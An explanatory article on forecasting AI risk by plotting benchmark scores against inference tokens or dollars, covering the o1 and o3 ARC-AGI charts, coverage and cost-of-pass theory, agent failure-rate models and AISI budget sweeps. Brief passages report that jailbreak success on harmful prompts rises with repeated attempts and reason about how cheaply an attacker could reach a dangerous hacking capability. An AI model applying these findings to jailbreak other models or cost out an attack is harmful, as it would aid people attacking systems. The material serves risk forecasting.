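# Forecasting AI risk from capability plotted against inference cost

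## What a capability curve is and what forecasters ask of it

Forecasting AI risk means estimating when AI systems will be able to do dangerous things, such as breaking into a company's network without human help, and who will be able to use them for it. Most forecasts begin with test scores. Researchers give successive models the same set of tasks (a benchmark), plot the scores against the models' release dates and extend the line. But a model's score on a hard task depends on how much computing the testers let it use while it works, so two laboratories can correctly report very different scores for the same model on the same tasks. A capability curve accounts for this by plotting the score against the tokens, dollars or time used to get it.

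### Inference compute and how a model spends it

A language model uses computing power in two stages. Its developer trains it once, at great expense, and each answer it then produces adds a small cost. The computing used to produce answers is called inference compute, or test-time compute. People usually measure it in tokens, the units of text (roughly a short word or part of one) that models read and write and that companies bill for. Current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model working as an agent also runs programs, looks at the results and tries again, sometimes for thousands of steps, and every step uses tokens.

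Testers set a token budget, which is the most tokens a model may use on one attempt. What counts against the budget differs from test to test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count everything the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning. Other evaluators limit only the output, the number of turns or the elapsed time. To compare their budgets with the usual ones, McFadyen and colleagues converted a limit of 250 turns on one software-engineering benchmark to about 16 million tokens.

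A model can use a given inference budget in two ways. In serial scaling, it makes one long attempt, with room to explore and to notice and fix mistakes. In parallel scaling, it makes many shorter attempts, and the tester or an automatic procedure picks an answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, gives a clear example of parallel scaling. On a hard American high-school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The method of choosing changed along with the number of attempts, so the gain did not come only from making more attempts. Still, a forecaster could honestly have used any of the three figures as o1's exam result.

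The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures their time horizons on hacking exercises. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that it completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model has a horizon of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the reported score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

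### The o1 and o3 charts

Capability curves reached a wide audience in late 2024 through two charts. The first came with o1 in September and showed exam accuracy climbing in a nearly straight line as test-time compute increased. Its horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles named ARC-AGI, explained at the time that accuracy goes up linearly while compute goes up exponentially. The score is roughly a + b·log₁₀(x), where x is the compute used. If b is ten percentage points, moving from 50% to 60% takes ten times the compute, and reaching 70% takes a hundred times the compute used at 50%.

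The second chart appeared in December, when ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's next model, o3, on the ARC-AGI puzzles. People find these puzzles easy, but versions of o1 had solved at most about 32%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 solved 75.7% of a set of 100 puzzles with six attempts at each, using a total of 33.5 million tokens. With 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 87.5% and used 5.7 billion tokens. Many readers saw this as a jump from 32% to 88% in three months.

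In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that he thought people had misread the chart comparing o1 and o3. He pointed out that logarithmic scales normally go on the vertical axis, where they make exponential progress look modest by showing it as a straight line. A logarithmic horizontal axis makes progress look more impressive, because it shrinks a huge increase in cost to a short distance. Compared with o1's low-compute run, o3's low-compute run used over ten times as much compute, and its high-compute run used over a thousand times as much. By Ord's figures, running o3 on a puzzle cost about $3,000, while an untrained person would solve it for $3.

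Ord's second complaint was that the published results never compared o1 and o3 at the same cost. The o3 points were higher than the o1 points but also much further to the right, with no overlap, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from spending more. A straight line didn't help much, because running an older model hundreds or thousands of times and keeping the best answer also produces a straight line over the middle of the range. Ord guessed that o1 did better than this brute-force method, but OpenAI had left the numbers off its compute axis. The o3 preview had also trained on part of ARC-AGI's public puzzle set.

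ARC Prize interpreted the same data differently. It held that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores, and that o3 was therefore a real advance. The two sides disagree about where the older models' curves would have levelled off, but their positions are closer than they sound, because Ord allowed that o1's curve might have levelled off below o3's scores. A few test runs at overlapping budgets would have helped a lot to settle the question.

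Ord also estimated how long the high score would stay uneconomic. He used Epoch AI's figures, in which the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 3 each year and the price of compute by about 1.4. Together these cut the cost by a factor of roughly 4 a year, so a thousandfold fall would take about five years. This forecast was too slow, as the cost fell by a factor of several thousand in well under two years. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* lists Claude Opus 4.8, released before the end of summer 2026, at 88.0% on the original puzzles for $0.67 each on its lowest setting. Years of exposure to the public benchmark presumably helped newer models. Ord's criticism of the comparison still holds, because it does not depend on his forecast.

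The o3 later released to customers was also a different model from the one on the chart. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that it scored 41% on low effort and 53% on medium, and OpenAI said that the preview's level of test-time compute was not available in the product. Charts of score against cost have since become common. ARC Prize maintains one, the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, where lines connect a single model's results at different levels of reasoning.

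### Four ways to turn a curve into a number

Ord wanted developers to show whole curves. When a curve shifts left, the same performance costs less by a constant factor, which he considered modest progress when costs grow exponentially. He was more impressed by a higher ceiling or a steeper slope. Forecasters usually need a single number that they can plot against time, but every way of reducing a curve to one number loses information.

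A July 2026 note from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, sorts out the options. It writes an agent's score as s_A(x), where x is expenditure in money, tokens or time. Two invented models show how the options differ:

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 20% |
| 10 million | 40% | 40% |
| 100 million | 42% | 60% |

The **score at fixed spending**, s_A(x̄), is model A's score at a budget x̄ that the tester picks. Most published evaluations report this. Model A wins at 1 million tokens, the two models tie at 10 million, and B wins at 100 million, so the choice of budget decides the ranking. METR considers this reading good enough when curves flatten early. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles at both of the effort settings tested, so a single number describes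 that result well. It describes the result on the harder second version slightly less well, because the score there went from 88.3% to 90.4%.

**Spending at fixed score**, s_A⁻¹(s̄), is the least expenditure that reaches a target score s̄ chosen by the tester. For a target of 50%, model B needs about 32 million tokens if its score rises linearly with the logarithm of tokens. Model A has no value at this target because it never reaches 50% within the tested range. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving tasks their predecessors could not and by solving tasks more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens on tasks already within reach. This measure is therefore not enough by itself, as it would be if each new model only matched the last one's scores with fewer tokens.

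**Score at the plateau.** The tester raises the budget until extra spending adds almost nothing, then reports the score. Model A's is about 42%. Model B has no plateau, and the reading is undefined. Someone also has to decide what "almost nothing" means. McFadyen and colleagues take the gain over the last doubling of the budget, scale it up to a tenfold increase, and treat anything under one percentage point as levelling off:

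g_cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

where y is the score and "cap" the largest budget tested. The scaling matters more than it might seem. On TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line, raising the budget from about 7.3 million tokens to 10 million added only 1.3 points on average, which looks like a plateau. But that is a short step on a logarithmic axis, equivalent to about nine points per tenfold increase, and all six models were still climbing by the rule above. A flat stretch can also come from the test itself, for example from a limit on turns or a timeout. And even a true plateau score leaves out what it cost to get there.

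The last option is to report the **slope**, which is how fast the score rises with spending. It can be given in points per tenfold increase in spending or, where the curve follows a power law, as the percentage gain in score for each 1% increase in spending. Model B gains 20 points per tenfold increase throughout, while Model A gains 10 at first and then 2. The slope doesn't show how high the score is, so a model going from 0% to 20% has the same slope as one going from 60% to 80% over the same increase in spending. Extrapolating from the slope is also risky, because no score can pass 100% and a curve that looks straight in the middle has to bend near the top. METR also warns that some tasks may show no consistent relationship between score and spending.

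METR describes another way to read the curve, which is to subtract the cost of the run from the value of the result. This requires someone to decide how much a point of score is worth. METR also describes a family of metrics that compare the agent's curve with a human's.

### Two questions for a risk forecaster

Which of these losses matters depends on which of two dates the forecaster wants to know. The first is the earliest date on which some model reaches the dangerous score s̄ at some level of spending, however high. The second is the earliest date on which a particular actor can afford that score, meaning that s_A⁻¹(s̄), converted into money at that day's prices, fits within the actor's budget. The first date can't be later than the second. The two may coincide for a government or a leading AI company, but a lone criminal may have to wait.

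McFadyen and colleagues make a similar distinction when they argue for testing over a wide range of inference costs. The expensive end of the curve shows what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the cheap end shows how accessible a capability is to everyone else.

A raw score from a single moderate budget is poor evidence of whether a capability exists at any price, and of how much it costs. If the model fails, it might still succeed on a higher budget, and the score doesn't show how high. If the model passes, the capability exists, but the budget is only an upper limit on its cost, since a smaller one might have been enough. The curve's plateau and slope help mainly with the first question, and the spending needed to reach a fixed score helps mainly with the second. Even a full curve can't quite prove that a capability is absent at every price, because every test stops at some budget.

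The ARC-AGI puzzles are harmless, but they illustrate the gap between when a capability first exists and when it becomes cheap. A score of about 88% cost thousands of dollars a puzzle in December 2024 and less than a dollar by mid-2026. Researchers disagree about how long such gaps usually last. Ord has argued more recently that current training methods leave a lasting burden of inference costs. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

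### Choosing the horizontal axis

Tokens are the natural unit for the first question because a tester can count them exactly, and the count doesn't change when a company changes its prices. They work best for comparing budgets on one model, since a large model uses far more compute per token than a small one.

Counting FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, removes that problem. FLOP is the right axis for estimating how many copies of a model a given stock of chips could run, or for comparing inference with training, which is also measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that a model uses two operations per active parameter for each token. Leading companies mostly don't publish their models' parameter counts, so outsiders can rarely plot the models that matter most on this axis.

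Dollars suit the second question, since an actor's budget is in money. METR adds that the total should include everything the work requires, such as the cost of running experiments, as well as the model's own tokens. But prices change and are sometimes unknown, so a dollar axis needs a date and a price list. For example, ARC Prize first estimated that the high-compute o3 run, which used 5.7 billion tokens, cost about $3,000 a puzzle. In spring 2025, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that the estimate had risen to around $30,000, because ARC Prize had switched to the prices of a different OpenAI model as its guide. By December 2025 it had switched again, and its table now lists $4,560 for the same run.

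Elapsed time matters when speed is part of the danger, for instance when an attacker has to finish before a defender notices. But it is a bad measure of cost, because attempts can run in parallel. The high-compute o3 run used about 170 times as many tokens as the low-compute run but took only about ten times as long per puzzle (13.8 minutes compared with 1.3).

Many charts join up points for a model's effort settings ("low", "medium", "high"), but a higher setting can cost less to run. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 test on interactive games, the model scored 38.6% on medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% on maximum effort for $26,098. Presumably a model that thinks harder about each move wastes fewer of them. The software around the model made a bigger difference. When ARC Prize let Astra keep its private reasoning from one request to the next, it scored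 between 96.7% and 99.9% on every setting, and no setting cost more than $23,457.

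## Theory: why spending more at test time raises scores, and where it stops

On the o1 and o3 charts, scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Without knowing what produces this trend, we can't predict where it might bend if we extend it. For parallel scaling, where a model makes many separate attempts at a task, elementary probability explains most of the trend.

### Many attempts at one task, and at many tasks

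Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, ten attempts give a 65% chance of success and a hundred make it almost certain. When p is small, the chance stays low until k gets near 1/p, then reaches 95% by 3/p. On a logarithmic axis, one task's curve is therefore a steep S, very different from o1's line, and climbs from 10% to 95% as the number of attempts grows about thirtyfold.

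A benchmark averages over many tasks, and the average of pass@k is called coverage: the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. Take a benchmark where half the tasks have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001:

| Attempts per task | Easy half | Hard half | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |

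Each tenfold increase in attempts adds between 22 and 28 points of coverage. The early gains come mostly from easy tasks and the later ones from hard tasks. With only two levels of difficulty, coverage plotted against the logarithm of attempts is roughly a straight line, and a wider spread of difficulty makes it straighter. If the values of p, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 1 in 100,000, coverage rises by almost exactly 20 points for each tenfold increase between 10 attempts and 10,000.

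Results on real benchmarks follow much the same pattern. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, mostly with 10,000 attempts per problem. For the fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real problem reports from public software projects, they stopped at 250 attempts to save money. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 15.9% of these reports with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Many of the coverage curves were close to straight over several factors of ten in the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues fitted them with c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants. The formula fitted most models and tasks well but was visibly off for some, such as a small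 Llama model writing formal proofs. More attempts didn't always help. The Pythia models, which were trained on little code, solved none of the problems in one programming set after 10,000 attempts at each.

For a single task, −log(pass@k) is close to (1 − p)^k once k is large, so it shrinks exponentially. In the fitted formula for the whole benchmark, it shrinks much more slowly, as the power law k^(−b) (writing b as a positive number from here on). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the hardest tasks. They proved that the power law appears when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then. Halving the share of unsolved tasks takes about twice as many attempts when b = 1 and ten times as many when b = 0.3, which means many more tasks are nearly impossible.

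They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful prompts used for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. On each problem or prompt, success improved exponentially, as the simple formula requires. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had shown no power law under jailbreaking. Attackers had succeeded on every prompt within their budget, so there was no tail of very hard prompts to slow the average improvement.

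This suggests a way to forecast a curve with less compute. A tester can estimate each task's p from a moderate number of attempts, fit a distribution to those estimates and calculate coverage at any k. On artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve, or needed 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute for the same accuracy. On real data the two methods agreed closely for the mathematics problems and less closely for the jailbreaks. The method is least reliable for tasks with very low p. A task with p = 0.001 has a 90% chance of remaining unsolved after a hundred attempts, so a tester often can't distinguish it from a task with p = 0. The fitted distribution's split between the two is therefore a guess, and the forecast at high budgets depends on it.

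### Recognising a right answer

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt gets the right answer, but a user still has to pick out that answer. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried two ways of choosing one answer per problem without the answer key: majority voting and a reward model (a second model trained to score answers). Accuracy with the best of these methods rose from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

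Majority voting stalls because, as attempts accumulate, the most common answer settles on the one the model is most likely to give. A few dozen attempts are usually enough to show that answer if it is right, but extra attempts can't correct a wrong one. A task with p = 0.001 adds to coverage at k = 1,000, but its correct answer almost never wins the vote because some wrong answer is nearly always more common than one in a thousand.

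A scoring program has a different problem, which is that it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the model keeps trying until the program accepts something. The accepted answer is then right with probability

p / [p + f(1 − p)]

With f = 1%, an accepted answer has a 92% chance of being correct on a task with p = 0.1, and a 9% chance on a task with p = 0.001. These chances don't depend on the number of attempts, so extra spending makes the model more likely to produce an accepted answer, but on hard tasks that answer is still usually wrong. Long runs of attempts are useful only if the checker's error rate is well below the model's success rate.

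Some fields have such checkers. Software can check formal proofs with almost no errors. Software tests are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. Of the 122 competition programming problems they examined, 35 had official solutions that failed the official tests. The model also never saw the tests for the competition problems, so a user without them could not have benefited from the gains in coverage.

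For a risk forecaster, it matters how quickly and safely an attacker can tell success from failure. Someone attacking a private copy of a program can see immediately whether the attack worked and try again, but a mistake in a laboratory procedure may take weeks to show up. In theory, repeated attempts should therefore help more with hacking than with laboratory work, unless the hacker is attacking a live network, where each failure might raise an alarm.

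### What a success costs

To turn success rates into money, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, defined the cost-of-pass of a model on a problem as

v = C / R

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the chance that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the model needs 1/R of them on average, which gives the formula. When R = 0 the cost-of-pass is infinite. A dollar per attempt and a one-in-ten chance of success make $10 per success.

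On this measure, a model with cheap attempts can be more expensive than one with costly attempts. Erol and colleagues compared ten models, letting a human expert take over any problem where the expert was cheaper. On competition mathematics, the average cost per problem was $15.33 with the small Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini, whose tokens cost far more. On two-digit addition, Llama-3.1-8B was the cheapest of the ten. They also measured the cost of majority voting and self-refinement, in which a model revises its own answer. Both raised accuracy somewhat, but rarely enough to justify the cost of the extra tokens.

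But the cheaper model sometimes solves more problems for less money on harder work too, if a checker is available. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek's model five attempts at each SWE-bench Lite problem, and it solved 29.62% of them for $10.80 in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51 with one attempt per problem. That is about 12 cents per solved problem for DeepSeek and 64 cents for Claude.

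Figures like these, which divide total spending by the number of problems solved, can mislead a forecaster. In the benchmark with two halves, the average success rate on one attempt is about 5%. At a dollar per attempt, that average suggests about $20 per success. But the easy tasks cost $10 each to solve and the hard ones $1,000, so solving a task picked at random costs $505 on average. Erol and colleagues avoid this error by computing the cost per success for each problem and then averaging. Their result is still only an expected cost. When R is small, there is a 37% chance that 1/R attempts will all fail, and an attacker who wants to be 95% sure of success needs to budget three times the cost-of-pass.

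### Long tasks and the half-life model

Dangerous tasks tend to be long, and an agent can go wrong at any point in them. The simplest account of how success falls with length comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, where a minute means a minute of work for a skilled human. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

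P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the half-life, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the probability of success. Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. He also took the memoryless failure rate as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

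The half-life model implies a very high cost-of-pass for long tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour and costs c per hour of task length. A one-hour task costs c per attempt and succeeds half the time, so the expected cost of a success is 2c. A four-hour task costs 4c per attempt and succeeds one time in 16, so the expected cost is 64c. For a task of length t and a half-life of h, the expected cost is c·t·2^(t/h). Cheaper tokens reduce this cost only in proportion to c, while a longer half-life shrinks the exponent.

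Several assumptions make the 64c estimate too high. The agent runs for all four hours even if it goes wrong in the first ten minutes. If it noticed every failure at once and started over, the expected cost would fall to about 22c. It also saves no work between attempts. If it could check its work every hour and restart from the last good hour, the task would become four one-hour tasks at 2c each, or 8c in total. Finally, the agent learns nothing from earlier attempts, whereas a person usually learns from failure. Brown and colleagues also kept their attempts isolated, and suggested letting later attempts build on earlier ones as an improvement.

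Saved progress also helps explain why serial scaling can beat parallel scaling. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right. A single run succeeds 12% of the time, and two separate runs give a 23% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agent can instead notice a failed step and retry it once, it succeeds 82% of the time with only about a tenth more work than a single run. It would take about 13 separate runs to match that. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, treat both kinds of scaling in one framework, as a random walk over a network of learned skills. From a simplified version, they derive accuracy that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and they find that the best strategy depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability. They built the theory to recover patterns already observed,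 so it is better evidence that a common mechanism is possible than that the patterns will continue.

The constant failure rate has not held up well either. It implies that the task length an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be four to six times shorter. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

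P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

With κ = 1 this is Ord's model, and with κ below 1 the failure rate falls over time. The estimated κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Better models had lower failure rates throughout, but their κ showed no clear trend. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his assumption of a constant failure rate. Agents do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than he had predicted.

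METR's own choice was a logistic curve, P = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]. Hamilton compared it with the Weibull on 14 language models, and each fitted better on seven. In the middle of the range they are nearly identical, but they imply wildly different costs for long tasks. The table below gives both curves a half-life of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, the middle of METR's range, and treats all tasks of a given length as equally hard:

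| Task length | Constant rate | Weibull (κ = 0.70) | Logistic (β = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2c | 2c | 2c |
| 4 hours | 64c | 25c | 17c |
| 8 hours | 2,048c | 160c | 56c |
| 40 hours | 44 trillion c | 440,000c | 1,000c |

Two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of more than 400 for a week's work, so a forecast of the cost of a long autonomous attack should not rest on either curve alone.

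The table may also be too optimistic, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come entirely from tasks whose failure rates are constant but differ from task to task. The apparent fall in the failure rate would then be an effect of averaging, much as averaging steep coverage curves produces a smooth one. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay. If an agent fails the same tasks every time, retrying helps little, and dividing the cost per attempt by the average success rate understates the expected cost, as it did in the $20 and $505 example.

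Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. Two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time if every task of a given length had a 50% chance of success, but 50% of the time if the agent always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% predicted if runs were independent. Much of the variation therefore seems to be between tasks, and the simple retry formula overstates how much retrying helps.

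Zhao also tested whether a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer. In four experiments with two open-weight models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Part of the effect came from longer lists in the prompt. The task was artificial, but the results suggest that splitting up a long job might make the individual steps easier, as well as saving progress.

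### Trading training for inference

A developer can also raise p by training a better model, so training and inference compute are partly interchangeable. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves, and varied the size of the search during play from one position to 512. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed only about one-fifteenth as much test-time compute to reach the same strength, until the search was down to its minimum of one position.

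For any one network, playing strength followed an S-curve in test-time compute, so more search eventually stopped helping. Jones was surprised that training compute and test-time compute could replace each other so easily, because he had thought test-time compute was much cheaper. He later reasoned that search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

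The ratio of 10 to 15 compares relative changes in two very different amounts of compute. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run, so a user who needs only one answer could spend 15 times more on it and avoid most of the training compute. A company that answers billions of questions would have to spend 15 times more on every one. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives an example in which a tenfold increase in training compute offsets a tenfold cut in inference compute. A developer that spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could spend 10 on each and get the same performance, reducing its total from 101 to 20. Mass-market developers therefore have a reason to train more and use less compute per answer. Someone who needs a dangerous capability once, and has a model that somebody else trained,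 has a reason to use more compute per answer.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) extended this trade-off beyond games in a survey whose results Epoch AI reproduces. As a rule of thumb, each technique lets a developer cut training compute about tenfold by increasing inference compute somewhat more than tenfold, or the reverse. The size of the possible trade depended most on how easily answers could be checked. When a machine can check answers with little effort, repeated attempts could replace up to a thousandfold difference in training compute, but this would take a millionfold increase in inference compute. When checking takes a lot of effort, they could replace only a tenfold difference, using about 28 times the inference compute. More recently, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a tenfold saving in training compute takes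 about 25 times the inference compute.

Developers can trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, only within limits. Villalobos and Atkinson plotted curves of equal capability, with training compute on one axis and inference compute on the other. Ruiloba Portilla describes these curves as L-shaped. Around the bend, a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other. Along one arm, the model has so little training that no amount of inference makes up for a further cut. This limit appears as a plateau when capability is plotted against inference compute. Along the other arm, the model already uses so little inference compute that extra training saves hardly any more of it.

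The position of the first arm matters most to a forecaster who wants the earliest date on which anyone could reach a dangerous score, because it sets the smallest training run that could ever be enough. Techniques can change that position. Villalobos and Atkinson had no estimate of how far chain-of-thought reasoning could extend the trade between training and inference compute, and o1 and its successors later made that technique the main way of spending inference compute.

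### How far a curve can be extended

Extrapolation can easily go wrong on the two-halves benchmark. Coverage rises by about 26 points per tenfold increase in attempts, so a straight line from 82% at 1,000 attempts predicts roughly 107% at 10,000, when the real figure is just under 100%. That error is obvious because coverage can't exceed 100%, but others are harder to detect. If the hard half were impossible, with p = 0 instead of 0.001, coverage would still be 5% with one attempt and 33% with ten, to the nearest point, but at 1,000 attempts it would be 50% instead of 82%. At ten attempts the two versions differ by only half a point, which is one task in a benchmark of 200, so a tester who stopped there would probably not have told them apart.

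A fitted curve can therefore be extended only while the mix of tasks, the method of checking and the model stay the same, and only as far as the fit is informative about the hardest tasks. The slope depends on the spread of task difficulty as much as on the model, so a curve from exercises with clearly defined goals doesn't carry over to real targets with a different spread. When a laboratory checks attempts against an answer key, its curve measures coverage, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves. An attacker without the key will succeed on a smaller share.

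A new model changes p on every task, by amounts that can't be predicted from the old model's curve. But Brown and colleagues found that curves for models of the same family, on the same tasks, had similar slopes and differed mainly by a sideways shift. Where that holds, a few cheap runs of a new model are enough to locate its whole curve. However, a sideways shift only lowers the cost of reaching the same scores, which was the smaller part of the progress that McFadyen and colleagues measured.

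## Controlled budget sweeps on general benchmarks

Probability can explain why a capability curve rises, but finding where a particular model's curve bends requires test runs. The runs also have to overlap in cost, and those in the published results for o1 and o3 did not. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, avoided that problem in a study published in June 2026 by giving six models the same tasks, tools and budgets.

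### Six models on five benchmarks

The models were three generations from each of two companies, released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The tasks came from five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of jobs at a command line, SWE-Bench Pro of changes to real software projects, and FrontierMath of expert-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of specialist questions from many academic fields. HealthBench contains medical conversations, and a second model grades each reply against a checklist that doctors wrote. (The paper also includes AISI's earlier results on two cyberattack benchmarks, where most curves were still rising at the largest budgets.)

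Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five of them, the test software reported whether each submitted answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In both cases, the model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended early if the model ran out of tokens or submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row.

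The budgets, between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, were far larger than these models' context windows. Whenever the text in context passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. Every run used this method, called context compaction, so the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed to the results.

Text also counts towards the budget each time the model rereads it. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns use 16 million tokens, or about 64,000 a turn, and rereading presumably accounts for most of them.

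### How much the larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues estimated the typical budget in published tests of each benchmark, then measured the performance gain from raising the budget from that level to their own limit. Where published budgets varied, they started from the highest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
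| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |

On the top two benchmarks, the spread in gains across models is almost as large as the average gain, so some models gained very little and others probably gained more than 20 points. The FrontierMath figure is especially rough because there are only 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems.

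Some of the small gains at the bottom of the table are more informative than others. On HealthBench, the largest budget was more than 600 times the typical one and the curve stayed flat, which is good evidence that extra tokens don't help these models in this set-up. On SWE-Bench Pro the budget didn't quite double, and on TerminalBench it increased by even less, so there was little room for a gain to show.

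AISI's blog post about the same research gives a very different impression of the two software benchmarks, mainly because it starts from a budget of 1 million tokens. It reports that increasing the budget from there to 10 million raised performance on them by about 25%, but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro have turn limits ranging from 50 to 250, equivalent to 473,000 to 16 million tokens. For TerminalBench, the equivalent range is 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens.

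For TerminalBench, the blog post's starting point seems the better guide to what ordinary scores miss, because the 7.3 million figure corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, the longest the benchmark allows for any task. The median limit is 15 minutes. In many other cases, readers can't tell which end of the range applies, because the source doesn't report a token limit. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for these benchmarks and the cyberattack ones, and found no token limit in 42 of them.

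### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve for three reasons, and the paper separates them task by task. **Reach** is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent attempts, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. **Reliability** is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach. **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them.

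For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues fitted a regression that scales release date from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest. The coefficients therefore estimate the change on tasks of average difficulty over the ten months between Opus 4 and GPT-5.4. The last column of the table below converts the logarithms into percentages.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
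|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

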